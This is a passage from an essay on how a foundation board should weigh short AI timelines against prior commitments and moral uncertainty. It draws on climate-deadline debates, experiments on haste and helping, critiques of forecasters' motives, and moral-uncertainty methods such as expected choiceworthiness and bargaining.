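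In the first half of the twentieth century, Americans built many dams that flooded the lands of the Seneca, the Lakota and other Indigenous peoples, and defended the dams as a response to the Soviet threat. In the 1950s, the Dalles dam in Oregon submerged Celilo Falls, a major fishery. A senator thanked "our Indian friends" for their "great donation", though some of them had to give up the only way of life they knew.

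Climate projects have done similar harm. Whyte quotes a report on Mount Elgon in Uganda, where a Dutch foundation and the Ugandan wildlife authority planted eucalyptus trees in the 1990s to offset emissions from Dutch power companies. According to the report, the authority violently drove out the Benet people who lived there, and park rangers killed more than 50 people in 2004.

Whyte thinks two assumptions make such acts easier to excuse. People assume the crisis is *unprecedented*, so they think they can learn little from the past. American officials and journalists have described the resettlement of Indigenous communities from eroding coasts as new, although the United States has been resettling Indigenous peoples since at least the nineteenth century. People also assume the crisis is *urgent*, so they treat harm to others as regrettable but acceptable, or don't consider it at all.

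Whyte contrasts this way of thinking with one that starts from relationships of care, consent and mutual responsibility, which he calls kinship. People who have such relationships can respond to sudden change together, but nobody can create them overnight. The philosophy podcast *Overthink* summarises his related idea of the "speed of consent" in *Climate Action with Kyle Whyte (Extended)*. According to this idea, governments should move only as fast as affected communities agree to, partly because policies last longer and work better when people support them.

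AI may be unprecedented, but Whyte's history shows that poor people have been asked before to give something up for everyone's safety. This doesn't mean that AI risk is exaggerated, since people can exploit a real danger as easily as an imaginary one. But the board should examine a claim of necessity especially hard when the people who declare the emergency are comfortable and the people who must make the sacrifice are poor and had no say.

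His view also has a drawback, which he partly admits when he says there is no guarantee that ecological problems will be repaired in the time it takes to build good relationships. Trust that takes until 2040 to build would come too late if AI killed everyone in 2030. But getting consent doesn't always take long. The clinics could answer a letter from the board within a fortnight, and a board that cites urgency as its reason for not writing to them probably expects them to refuse.

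### The twelve-year climate deadline

Climate campaigners have already tried organising politics around a date. In October 2018, the UN's climate panel reported that global warming would probably reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. Newspapers took the early end of the range and announced that the world had 12 years to avoid catastrophe.

In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019), Shinichiro Asayama, Rob Bellamy and colleagues wanted the panel to challenge this claim publicly. They argue that most climate damage will come gradually or intermittently, so people who expect sudden disaster at the deadline may stop believing scientists when the date passes without one. A deadline also encourages governments to judge policies only by whether they meet it, and to overlook whether they are just. Governments might "borrow time" by reflecting sunlight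 away from the Earth, which would hold temperatures down without cutting emissions. At worst, leaders could use the language of emergency to justify authoritarian rule.

Some climate deadlines have passed. In 2017, seven prominent figures in climate policy published "Three years to safeguard our climate" in *Nature*. When the three years ended, Legal Planet's *The Danger of Climate Change Deadlines* (2020) discussed what should happen next. One answer is that cutting emissions is still worthwhile, because each further bit of warming does more damage.

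Some writers defend deadlines. In *Climate Deadline or No Climate Deadline?*, the blogger Dierickx (2019) points out that climate politics is already built around a temperature target, and finds the case against a deadline fairly conservative. Asayama and colleagues themselves say that the 12-year headlines helped to set off school strikes and the British parliament's declaration of a climate emergency. If the danger is real and people have ignored it for decades, a simplified date that prompts them to act may do more good than harm.

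An AI takeover could be impossible to reverse, so a deadline for preventing one makes more literal sense than a deadline for 1.5°C. But climate scientists can estimate when warming will reach 1.5°C because temperature rises almost in proportion to the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted, and nobody knows of a similar relationship for predicting when a takeover would happen. If AI safety groups tell the public that everything depends on 2030 and nothing dramatic happens, people may be less willing to listen to them in 2031, when the danger could be greater.

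### When delay is the injustice

In a real emergency, waiting can also be unjust. Suppose a hurricane will reach a city in two days, and the mayor holds public meetings in every district before she orders buses to evacuate people. Families with cars will leave anyway, so the delay will mostly strand people who are too poor, old or ill to get out by themselves, even though the meetings were meant to respect them.

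McLaughlin (2024), in *Existential Risk, Climate Change, and Nonideal Justice*, considers whether a threat to human survival could permit forms of protest that would normally be wrong. He recognises the worry that talk of extinction can look like a "blank cheque". But he warns that opponents of climate action routinely accuse protesters of exaggerating, and that this accusation has helped to block cuts in emissions.

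McLaughlin also notes that radical protesters usually do much less than their language suggests. The writer Andreas Malm weighs property rights against a danger whose importance he thinks approaches infinity, yet he recommends, among other things, letting down the tyres of large cars and informing the owners. McLaughlin leaves open how far protesters may go, but Malm's example shows that someone can believe the stakes are almost unlimited and still accept strict limits on what he does to other people.

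Whyte accepts that crises happen. One of his examples is from the mid-twentieth century, when the United States moved many Indigenous families into large cities. Women there ran households where newcomers could find a meal, a bed, advice and news from home. The women could help quickly because they already had the relationships the work required.

Hospitals can similarly prepare by agreeing on triage rules with the public before ventilators run out. A board that expects transformative AI by 2030 has about three years' warning, far more than the mayor has. It can ask the clinics now which payments could wait, and agree with them on what would count as an emergency.

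## Timelines as evidence and timelines as pressure

A guest at a party learns that the last train leaves at 11.40. That is a good reason to go at eleven, but it may also fluster her so much that she leaves without her keys, even though fetching them would take ten seconds.

A forecast about AI can affect a board as evidence and as pressure. It works as *evidence* when it changes the probabilities the board gives to different futures, and therefore the value of its options. The adviser's forecast did this when it raised the board's probability of short timelines from 0.3 to 0.6 and put the fast grant ahead of the slow one. A forecast works as *pressure* when it changes what the members notice, whom they consult and which objections they hear as they deliberate. The same forecast might lead the chair to skip a phone call to the clinics, or to stop inviting the colleague who asks awkward questions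 about leverage.

Whether a board feels pressured by a forecast doesn't show whether the forecast is accurate. If an opportunity really is about to disappear, another month of discussion risks losing it, so a sensible board will deliberate for less time. Pressure becomes a problem when it leads people to skip steps they had time for.

### Seminary students in a hurry

*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) describes the best-known experiment on haste and moral behaviour. In December 1970, the researchers sent 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary, one at a time, to record a short talk in another building. Some had to speak about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite walk past an injured man and a Samaritan stops to help. The others had to speak about careers for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were late, told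 others to go straight over, and told the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in an alley doorway with his eyes closed, coughing and groaning.

| What the assistant said | Students who offered help |
|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 63% (5 of 8) |
| Go straight over | 45% (10 of 22) |
| You're late | 10% (1 of 10) |

The groups are uneven because the experimenters made a mistake when randomly assigning students. They are also so small that if one more late student had stopped, the rate in that group would have doubled. The experiment is therefore better evidence that hurry reduces helping than of the size of the effect.

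In the study, 53% of the students who were about to discuss the parable of the Good Samaritan helped, against 29% of the others. The gap wasn't statistically significant, but with 40 students a fairly large effect could easily fail to reach significance. The study therefore doesn't prove, as people often say it does, that even thinking about the Good Samaritan makes no difference. *The Good Samaritan Experiment* (2008), a short blog note, also warns readers not to rely on that claim.

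When the experimenters asked afterwards, nearly all the hurried students remembered the man and agreed he might have needed help. Some said they hadn't realised it as they passed. Others arrived looking anxious, and seemed to have decided to keep going because the experimenter was relying on them. Darley and Batson attribute their choice to "conflict, rather than callousness". In a follow-up that Batson and others published in 1978, hurry reduced helping mainly among students who believed the experimenter badly needed them, which fits this explanation.

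A board could fail the clinics in either way. If its members discuss the pledge and decide that AI matters more, they have overridden a duty, and they can defend the decision or admit that it was wrong. If they are so worried about AI that nobody thinks of the nurses, they have neglected the duty without weighing it. The follow-up also suggests that a worthy purpose doesn't keep people from overlooking a duty, since the students who thought their errand mattered were the ones who walked past.

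### Urgent tasks and scarce time

People may also favour a task simply because it expires soon. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) lists good reasons for doing urgent tasks first: their rewards may be quicker and more certain, important tasks may be harder, and people may plan to do the important ones later. Its experiments tested whether people would still favour urgent tasks without these reasons.

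In one experiment, 124 people chose between a task that earned three chocolates and one that earned five. When the three-chocolate task was available for only ten minutes and the other for 24 hours, 31% chose the smaller reward, the Press Herald reports. Without the difference in urgency, 13.3% did, according to *Mere Urgency Effect* in the marketing newsletter Why We Buy. Later experiments with money gave similar results, and the effect was stronger in people who felt busy. Zhu told Medical Xpress (2018) that such people act on "an illusion of expiration". The later experiments came from the same team, so they are weaker evidence than independent replications would be. Even in the urgent condition, most people chose the five chocolates.

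Zhu and colleagues deliberately made the deadline irrelevant to which task was better, but a deadline for AI safety research may matter a great deal. The board would make the mistake they describe only if it chose the fast grant when the slow one would do more good, which is the case at the original probability of 0.3.

Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir (2012) studied scarcity by having people play games with either many or very few guesses, shots or seconds. In a quiz game, some players with little time could borrow seconds from later rounds at interest. They concentrated hard on the current round but borrowed so heavily that they did worse overall than players who couldn't borrow. A foundation that spends its reserves and wears out its staff to meet a deadline is borrowing in much the same way.

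Replications have supported only part of this work. One of the original experiments seemed to show that players with few guesses in a word game did worse on a later test of attention, as if scarcity had tired them. Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated it with a larger sample in 2018 and didn't find the effect. Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir then reran their own experiments and didn't find it either, but they did find that scarcity led people to borrow more. So there is better evidence that scarcity makes people borrow from the future than that it reduces their mental capacity in general.

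### Moral judgements against the clock

The experiments don't show that haste makes people more willing to break promises or harm others. If it did, that would be a serious problem for anyone reasoning under a deadline.

Rand, Greene and Nowak (2012) put people in groups of four and asked each to decide how much money to contribute to a common project. Those who had to decide within ten seconds gave more than those who had to wait, which suggested that people's first impulse is to cooperate. Twenty-one laboratories then repeated the experiment and found that contributions differed by less than half a percentage point when they compared everyone in the two conditions.

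When the laboratories counted only people who had obeyed the time limits, the hurried group gave about ten percentage points more. But this left out about two-thirds of the hurried group, who had missed the limit. Those who answered in time may have been unusual, for example because they already knew they wanted to be generous. If so, the difference mostly reflects which people answer quickly and is little evidence of how haste affects them.

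Studies of moral dilemmas have given mixed results too. Suter and Hertwig (2011) found that, in some difficult cases, people who had to answer quickly were less willing to sacrifice one person to save several. But Tinghög and colleagues (2016) tested more than 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States and found that time pressure had no effect on their answers to such dilemmas or on their gifts to charity.

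These results are compatible with what happened in the alley, because the researcher in a dilemma experiment puts the moral question to people, while the seminary students had to notice it for themselves. Haste may therefore affect what people notice more than how they judge it, although no single experiment here compared the two. If so, a hurried board could protect itself with little effort by having someone read out, before the vote, the list of people to whom it has made commitments.

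### From minutes to years

None of these experiments lasted longer than a day or so, while the board is planning for several years. Its members can take time to consider a proposal, ask an expert and change their minds months later, which the seminary student who was running late could not do. A study of ten students who were late for an appointment doesn't show that people with short AI timelines make bad decisions.

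But people carry out long plans through many short decisions. A board that expects AI by 2030 still votes at the end of a two-hour meeting, and a tired programme officer still chooses which email to answer. If urgency briefly narrows attention, it could do so hundreds of times before 2030. The finding that people who feel busy are more drawn to urgent tasks makes this more plausible, though they may differ from others in many ways.

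In *Navigating the Balance Between Urgency and Importance*, a University of Waterloo thesis, people played a game in which each task had a deadline and a point value. Players who could plan the order of their tasks in advance balanced deadlines and points well and scored close to the best possible total. Philanthropy is much harder than a game with known deadlines and points, but a board can also plan ahead by deciding how it will compare grants before anyone presents an alarming forecast.

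Organisations can also make haste worse. If the director is frightened, her staff may stop bringing her bad news. Laboratory experiments on individuals can't show how often this happens, so the board has to look at its own records. If it rejected half its applications last year and has approved every AI proposal since the forecast, it should find out why.

### Who gains from short timelines

A critic may think the pressure exists because some people benefit from it. In her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", Jessica Taylor, who had worked in AI safety research, argued that social and financial incentives push people towards timelines that are too short. Executives attract investment with bold predictions, and groups that warn of danger attract donors. Researchers who believe AGI is near also have a reason to keep their arguments secret, since publishing them might help someone build it, but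 outsiders then can't check the arguments. Taylor cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected "the singularity" within ten years.

Taylor's readers objected to the word "scam", since she was mostly describing honest people with unconscious biases. They also pointed out that someone could write a similar essay about long timelines. Many AI researchers in 2019 had a motive to sound cautious, because they feared that inflated hopes would collapse and that they would lose their funding, as had happened before. Taylor said that she would have written something very different, or nothing, if the technical arguments for early AGI had convinced her. So even for her, the case against short timelines depended partly on those arguments. AI then improved much faster than many sceptics expected, and six years later one reader admitted that they had badly underestimated its practical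 importance.

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) makes the broader accusation that AI leaders promote AGI through "deep hype". Hype about a gadget ends when customers try it, but deep hype promises to transform civilisation at some vague future date, so nobody can test the promise now and investors stay interested for years. On this account, AI leaders describe AGI as close when they want money and light regulation, and as distant or uncertain when someone might hold them to a date. The paper claims that shifting timelines often reflect funding cycles and competition between companies. It argues that warnings of extinction also help AI leaders, because they present the people building AI as the ones who can be trusted to control it.

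This argument is partly persuasive, because a company raising money has a reason to sound confident and a vague prediction is hard to refute. But Belsunces Gonçalves doesn't compare the dates of forecasts with the dates of funding rounds, which would be the natural way to test the claim about funding cycles. The paper also treats AGI as technically infeasible without showing that it is. And if hopeful predictions, frightening ones, early dates and late dates all count as hype, it is hard to see what a sincere forecaster could do differently. The AI Futures Project at least names milestones that people will be able to check in 2027 and 2028.

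Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, who writes about AI safety, is baffled by the suggestion that warnings of doom are a kind of advertising. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *AI Timelines and Human Psychology (with Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse)*, she says that telling people your product might kill everyone is not a good marketing ploy. That is a fair reply to the idea that the warnings are *only* advertising, but a weaker one to the claim that they bring influence, since a government may well ask the people who seem to understand a danger to help write the rules.

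An adviser's motives affect how much the board should learn from what he says. Suppose an adviser with nothing to gain would announce short timelines 70% of the time if they were true and 20% of the time if they weren't. His announcement is 3.5 times as likely if they are true, so it should raise the board's probability of short timelines from 0.3 to 0.6. Now suppose his job depends on alarming people, and he would make the announcement 90% of the time if they were true and 75% of the time if they weren't. His announcement is then only 1.2 times as likely if they are true, so it should raise the board's probability from 0.3 to only about 0.34. The slow grant is still the better choice, because the fast one becomes better only above about 0.37.

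An adviser's claim gives the board no reason to go below 0.3, even if the adviser would say the same thing whatever the facts. A motive weakens a claim as evidence without making it false. The motive also matters less when the adviser brings data that others can check. A doctor, for example, can ignore a drug company employee's praise for the company's new drug and read the trial.

People also have motives to dismiss short timelines. A student who has just borrowed money to train as a translator would rather not hear that machines will soon do the work. A board member who founded the nets programme may be quick to find fault with any forecast that threatens it. A board that distrusts the adviser therefore can't treat long timelines as the safe assumption. As a comment on *Against AGI Timelines* points out, no forecast is the default, and the arguments for a late arrival are just as sketchy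 as those for an early one.

Forecasters can also influence one another without any motive. If five advisers all took their date from the same report, the board has heard only one forecast. In the Future of Life Institute interview, the host worries about this bandwagon effect. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks it is real but probably not the main reason timelines have shortened, because academic researchers outside these circles have also moved their estimates from the 2060s to the 2040s. She suggests adjusting slightly towards later dates to allow for it.

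### Living with a near date

Personal accounts from people in AI safety can show what some of them feel, but not how many feel it or whether their forecasts are right.

Hastings-Woodhouse describes moving between two states of mind. In the "fast world", she reads about AI online, talks to other worried people and feels that everything may be different in two years. In the "slow world", she goes to the pub or watches a film with her housemates, who don't think about AI at all. She says staying in the fast world is like keeping a hand in ice water, and sooner or later she wants to pull it out. Her interviewer also finds it unhealthy to stay in the fast world for long. He misses commitments that take time, even small ones like planting something in a garden.

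She doesn't think people have to live by their forecasts all the time. In her work she plans for the possibility that AGI will arrive within five years, but in her private life she tries to act as if the world in fifty years will be much like today's. She saves money, partly because the forecast might be wrong. Becker, the expert who stopped paying into his pension, made the opposite choice.

Hastings-Woodhouse has another reason for protecting the slow world. She says that someone who expects everything to end soon may care less about other people. A friend's engagement seems less happy if you don't expect the couple to have a long future, and a relative's illness seems less sad. A board member who lives in the fast world may therefore find it hard to take an obligation such as a nurse's three-year contract seriously. But on the board's own figures there is only a 6% chance that AI arrives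 soon and kills everyone, so the nurse will very probably need her salary, and the forecast weakens her claim far less than the member's feeling does.

Dread can also affect which projects attract people. Hastings-Woodhouse would like the AI safety community to divide its work among projects that produce results in two years, five years and decades. Yet she thinks few people would volunteer for the long ones, because it is demoralising to spend years on something with an even chance of being useless. If she is right, slow projects may lack staff even when they would do more good.

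Several people at an effective altruism conference told her that her essay on the two worlds had helped them. This suggests the strain is fairly familiar there, although people who felt fine had no reason to tell her so. Salamon also reports watching people burn out. The board can't determine from either account how common burnout is, or whether it is more common than in medicine or politics.

### Five questions and a board meeting

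A board can't read its members' minds, but it can look for signs that a deadline is doing more than the evidence warrants. Five questions are useful:

1. Would the plan change if the forecast moved later?
2. Has anyone stated a probability?
3. Would the board accept the same haste for a rival cause?
4. Does the deadline pick out a particular action?
5. Has anyone answered the objections, or only postponed them?

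Suppose the board meets with its $100 million still uncommitted. The adviser says transformative AI is coming "any day now" and asks the board to vote tonight to give all the money to the fast grant. Paul, the treasurer, asks whether the AI company whose systems the researchers will test would pay for the work. The adviser says they can sort that out after the money has gone. Harriet, who founded the nets programme, says she has heard this sort of thing before and will vote for nets whatever he says.

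Ines, the chair, asks the adviser how likely he thinks short timelines are, and he says 60%. This helps, because "any day now" had made them sound certain. If short timelines were certain, the slow grant would save only 16,000 lives, fewer than the nets. At 60%, it would save an expected 26,400, so it is still worth discussing.

She then asks what he would recommend if next month's forecasts brought the figure back down to 30%. He says he would still choose the fast grant because a 30% chance is terrifying. He's right that it is terrifying, but at 30% the slow grant would save 5,600 more lives in expectation. So either he has a reason for preferring the fast grant that he hasn't mentioned, or he is choosing it out of fear. A plan can reasonably stay the same when the forecast changes, since nets would be a good purchase on almost any timeline. But someone who defends a plan because of a date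 should be able to say which date would change his mind.

Paul remembers that in March a charity fighting a cholera outbreak asked for an immediate grant, and the board took two weeks to check its figures while people were dying of cholera. If the board thinks that check was reasonable, it needs a reason to skip one now. The adviser could give a good one, for instance that the AI opportunity will be gone in two weeks, whereas the chance to fund the cholera charity was still there after the check.

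Ines asks what will be too late, and when. She learns that the company will release its next system in eight weeks and that the researchers need five weeks to prepare, so the board has three weeks to decide. "AI by 2030" was a reason to act soon, but it didn't justify requiring a vote on Thursday. The board has to vote this month because of the release date.

That leaves time for Paul's objection, which could decide the matter. If the company would have paid for more than 54% of the work anyway, the grant would do less good than nets. But the board can vote before settling how much weight to give people born in 2300 if the fast grant comes out ahead without counting them and counting them would only strengthen the case for it. Postponing an objection is reasonable when no likely answer would change the decision, or when the board could easily reverse the decision later.

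Paul rings the company on Friday and learns that it would have paid for 30% of the work anyway. The fast grant's expected benefit falls from 43,600 lives to 30,520, which is still more than the slow grant or the nets would save. The adviser had been hurrying the board, but he was right about which option saves the most lives.

Ines also asks Harriet, who has been treating the forecast as something to resist, what probability of short timelines would change her vote. Harriet first says that none would. When Ines presses her, she explains that she counts saving the life of one of the world's poorest children as twice as important as saving an average life. By that standard the nets score 40,000 and the fast grant 30,520, so she has a reason to vote for nets that doesn't depend on distrusting the adviser. But if she became certain of short timelines, the fast grant's expected benefit would be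 64,000 lives, or 44,800 after subtracting the 30% that the company would have paid for. That is more than the nets' 40,000, so by her own standard she should then vote for the fast grant.

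## Dividing resources when timelines and moral principles are both uncertain

The board's meeting did not settle when AI will arrive or how much extra weight the poorest people should get, and more discussion may not settle either question. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, working in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. Moral philosophers have disagreed for much longer, and the board still has to spend the money.

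### Planning without a date

A forecaster who names a single year leaves out most of what she believes. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord uses Kokotajlo, whom many people associate with very early dates, as an example. When Ord wrote, Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then. His median was 2030, and he left at least a 10% chance that it would take until after 2050. (His forecasts have since moved earlier.) Such AI was most likely to arrive in the next American presidential term, but planning only for that term would have ignored 65% of his probability.

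Since well-informed people disagree so much, Ord thinks everyone should spread their probability over a wide range of dates. He warns against choosing a convenient date and justifying it by noting that some experts find it credible. A mayor who hears that the volcano beside his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't carry on as if it won't. Ord also warns against waiting until the date is clear, because by then only hasty, clumsy measures may be left.

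Suppose the company that would have paid for part of the fast grant's research cuts its budget, so the grant again saves an expected 43,600 lives under the adviser's forecast. The board could put all its money into the fast grant, all into the slow grant, or half into each. The table shows the expected lives saved on each timeline, assuming half the money does half as much good.

| | Short timelines | Medium timelines | Long timelines |
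|---|---|---|---|
| All on the fast grant | 64,000 | 16,000 | 8,000 |
| All on the slow grant | 16,000 | 48,000 | 32,000 |
| Half on each | 40,000 | 32,000 | 20,000 |

Nets would save 20,000 lives on any timeline. If the board divides the money between the two AI grants, it can expect to save at least that many whenever AI arrives, which isn't true of either grant alone. Under the adviser's forecast, dividing the money saves an expected 35,000 lives, well below the 43,600 expected from the fast grant alone. The gap is much smaller if the board settles on a 40% chance of short timelines, halfway between the adviser's figure and Ord's one in five. The fast grant would then save an expected 33,100 lives or so and the slow grant about 31,100, so dividing the money would save only about 1,000 fewer than the fast grant.

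Ord thinks people working on AI probably undervalue projects that take five years or more. If someone's best option would take five to ten years to pay off, he guesses that it would still be their best option about half the time after they accounted for AI timelines.

He adds that anyone who takes seriously the chance that AI arrives late should be less willing to compromise her values to please the people who now run companies and governments. The board's pledges are also affected. If the board breaks its word to the clinics because it expects AI soon, and AI arrives in 2038, the board will spend a decade looking for partners who still trust it.

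Sarma and colleagues set out a common argument for preparing for transformative AI to arrive early. If it arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared early has merely trained experts and built testing laboratories sooner than it needed them.

Money spent on speculative dangers, however, can't be used to solve present problems. Hasty regulation can also protect large companies from smaller rivals and discourage useful research. People easily overlook these harms, since nobody can count the inventions that researchers never tried to make. And if a small chance of catastrophe always justifies more precaution, it can justify almost any amount of spending.

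They favour measures that are useful on many timelines, such as hiring people who can test AI systems. This works well for a government that can pay for testers and still meet its other duties. It helps the board less, because if the board prepares for AI too early, 20,000 people will die whom nets would have saved.

The review also recommends agreeing in advance on what would prompt a reassessment. Two of its examples are AI systems that independently complete software projects lasting several weeks, and AI that automates more than half of AI research. Either would cast doubt on long timelines. The board also needs a trigger that would cast doubt on short timelines, such as reaching the end of 2028 without any company relying on automated researchers.

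Sarma and colleagues caution against triggers that set off a fixed response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and mastered tests that researchers expected to stay difficult for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. It is hard to know in advance which milestone will matter or how to respond to it. So the board should commit to meeting again when a trigger occurs, rather than to moving a particular sum.

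The researchers found wrong and invented citations in the language models' drafts of the review, and each co-author then checked every reference. The arguments about early and late preparation depend little on those references, so readers can judge the arguments themselves.

### Putting moral views on one scale

Suppose the board is also unsure which moral view is right. A credence is a degree of confidence, and the board's credences are:

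- 0.5 that it should save as many lives as possible;
- 0.3 that it should give priority to the worst off, counting a life saved among the poorest people three times;
- 0.2 that it should meet its duties first.

It has promised $20 million of the fund to rural clinics, which save as many lives per dollar as nets and treat people who are just as poor.

The best-known method for such cases is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) is the standard book on it. An act's choiceworthiness is how strong the reasons for it are according to a moral theory. The board weights each theory's score for an option by its credence in that theory, much as an expected value calculation weights outcomes by their probability.

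| Use of the fund | Lives saved | Score with triple weight for the poorest | Promise to the clinics |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million to the fast grant | 43,600 | 43,600 | Broken |
| $80 million to the fast grant, $20 million to the clinics | 38,880 | 46,880 | Kept |
| $80 million to nets, $20 million to the clinics | 20,000 | 60,000 | Kept |

If the board leaves duties out, giving everything to the fast grant scores (0.5 × 43,600) + (0.3 × 43,600) = 34,880. Paying the clinics and giving the rest to the fast grant scores 33,504, and paying the clinics and buying nets scores 28,000. To include duties, the board has to say how many lives keeping the promise is worth on the view that puts duties first. If that number is more than 6,880, paying the clinics and giving the rest to the fast grant scores highest, because 0.2 × 6,880 = 1,376, the gap between the top two scores.

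It is hard to see where such a number could come from. People who put duties first don't usually think a promise is worth a certain number of lives. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note that many philosophers doubt whether different theories share a common scale. One theory may only divide acts into permitted and forbidden, while another only ranks outcomes from worse to better.

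One advantage of the method is that it takes account of how much is at stake. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 10% chance that eating meat is seriously wrong, and she likes the lentils almost as much as the lamb. Ordering the lentils seems sensible, even though she thinks the lamb is probably fine. Defenders of the method add that people already deal with uncertain facts by weighing probabilities against stakes, and ask why moral uncertainty should be different.

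But the theory with the largest numbers can determine the result. Even a 1% credence in a view that counts a quadrillion future people adds about 55 million lives to the fast grant's score. If the board put the rest of its credence in the view that triples the weight of the poorest, nets would score higher only if its credence in counting future people were below about three in a million.

This is another form of fanaticism, caused by a small credence in a theory rather than a small chance of success. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) rejects the method for this reason and proposes alternatives. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of a donor who can save a child from malaria or fund a group that converts people to a religion to save them from hell. She thinks the religion is very unlikely to be true, but if it is, saving a soul is astronomically more valuable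 than saving a life. Under the method, she may therefore have to fund the conversions. MacAskill and his co-authors defend accepting this kind of result.

Theories that assign the largest values can also count against funding AI research. If the board has even a 1% credence that breaking a promise is infinitely bad, then under this method it must pay the clinics, no matter how many lives the AI grant would save. A board that expects the method to favour AI research should check whether it has left out such theories.

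### Dividing the money instead

The board could divide the fund in proportion to its credences, giving $50 million to the fast grant, $30 million to nets and $20 million to the clinics. Under the adviser's forecast, this would save an expected 21,800 + 6,000 + 4,000 = 31,800 lives, which is 11,800 fewer than if everything went to the fast grant. But the board would help the poorest people, keep its promise and still spend half its money on AI.

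Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, adopted a looser version of this approach, which its co-founder Holden Karnofsky explained in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He estimated that campaigns for better treatment of hens did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as a top malaria charity if a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's. If hens' suffering doesn't matter, the campaigns did no good. He found several such outlooks plausible, so he wanted to put substantial money behind each, though not necessarily equal amounts.

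Part of his argument is that a cause can run out of good opportunities. He guessed that in areas such as AI risk, giving ten times as much might achieve only twice as much. Suppose a funder can make ten grants across ten causes, and the first grant to the best cause does five units of good, while the first grant to any other does one. At that rate, giving all ten grants to the best cause would do ten units of good, but giving one to each cause would do fourteen.

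If the fast grant's returns fall off at that rate, half the money would save about 81% as many lives as the full $100 million, or 35,400. The nets and the clinics would save another 10,000, for a total of 45,400, compared with 43,600 if the board gave everything to the fast grant. So even someone who cares only about the number of lives saved should divide the money. But Karnofsky's figure was a rough guess about a much larger funder, and he accepted that this argument fails if one cause is hundreds of times better than the rest.

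He also imagined people with different values making an agreement before any of them knew who would become rich. They might agree that whoever did should put some money into the others' most important causes. The rich person would lose at most half of what she could have achieved for her own cause, and the others would gain a great deal. This gives the board a reason to fund nets even if most of its members care more about AI.

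Dividing the money strictly by credence has several problems. One is that duties can't always be divided in proportion to the board's confidence in them. If the board had promised the clinics $40 million, giving them $20 million would break half its promise. The board couldn't justify limiting the nurses' contract to a fifth of the fund by saying it was only 20% sure about duties. The duty not to defraud donors requires no spending and applies to all $100 million.

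Some choices also can't be divided. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. They favour a voting system in which each side's chance of winning matches its share of the votes. If this were applied literally, a board that was 10% confident that fraud was justified might roll a ten-sided die to decide whether to commit it. One of Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant finds this sort of randomising plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive. They suggest, as one alternative, choosing the option with the best chance of winning, which would rule out fraud here.

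Dividing money can also waste it. Kaczmarek and colleagues describe Jane, who is equally torn between a theory on which creating happy people is good and another on which creating anyone is wrong. If she gives half her savings to a fertility programme and half to a contraception programme, the effects cancel out. Buying bed nets would have been better on both theories.

They solve this by imagining that a representative of each theory owns a share of the money and may trade with the others. Suppose Jane's two representatives each score their own favourite programme 10, the other's favourite −10 and the nets 3. Splitting the money evenly between the two favourites is worth 0 to each representative, and giving it all to nets is worth 3, so they should agree on nets. When several deals are possible, the representatives choose the one with the largest product of their gains. Multiplying all of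 one representative's scores by a thousand doesn't change which deal wins, so no representative can take over by using enormous numbers.

Trading could also help the board with honesty and promises. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss an example from Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt in which Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to efforts to prevent extinction. One of her moral theories gives much more weight to preventing extinction, and the other gives much more weight to not killing. If she considers both decisions together, the best bargain is to give the money to preventing extinction and not to kill anyone.

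The board could make a similar bargain. Members who put duties first might accept a large AI grant if the others agreed never to deceive a donor or break a contract to pay for it. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt present Jenny's case as a problem for bargaining, because if she took each decision separately, there would be nothing to trade between her theories. What she ought to do would then depend on which decisions she happened to consider together. That is a serious objection to bargaining as a general theory, but a board can deal with it in practice by discussing its grants and promises at the same meeting.

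### A loan from the worst off

Suppose the board divides the fund in proportion to its credences. The adviser manages the $50 million for AI, and Harriet manages the $30 million for the worst off. He asks to borrow $20 million of her money for the fast grant. If transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2032, he will pay back $30 million from the AI programme's future income.

The loan makes the adviser take some responsibility for his forecast. If he expects AI by 2030, he should be willing to promise repayment in 2032, because he will probably never have to pay it. If he hesitates, Harriet learns something about how confident he is. The loan also protects her programme if he keeps postponing the predicted date. Without it, he could say in 2032 that AI will arrive in 2037 and ask for more money.

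Whether $30 million is enough depends on the chance of repayment. With $20 million, Harriet could buy nets that save 4,000 lives now. With $30 million in 2032, she could save 6,000 at the same price. So she breaks even only if the chance that AI hasn't arrived by then is at least two in three. On the adviser's own forecast it is at most 40%, and he would have to offer her $50 million. If Harriet thinks the chance is 80%, she expects the loan to save 4,800 lives and may think it a good deal. Both of them can be happy with the loan because they disagree about the date. (Harriet might also accept less than $50 million because the research protects poor people too.)

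Oddly, under the terms, the adviser owes nothing if transformative AI arrives in 2029 and goes well, even though the fund may be richer than ever and many people may still be poor. It would be fairer to require repayment unless a catastrophe makes it impossible. The board puts the chance of an early catastrophe at only 6%, so under that rule Harriet could be fairly confident of getting her $30 million. If malaria had disappeared by 2032, she could spend the money on whatever the poorest people needed most.

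But, as with any delay in buying nets, repaying the loan can't help the children who die in the meantime. The loan would result in 4,000 deaths now and, in 2032, save 6,000 other people, most of whom haven't been born yet.

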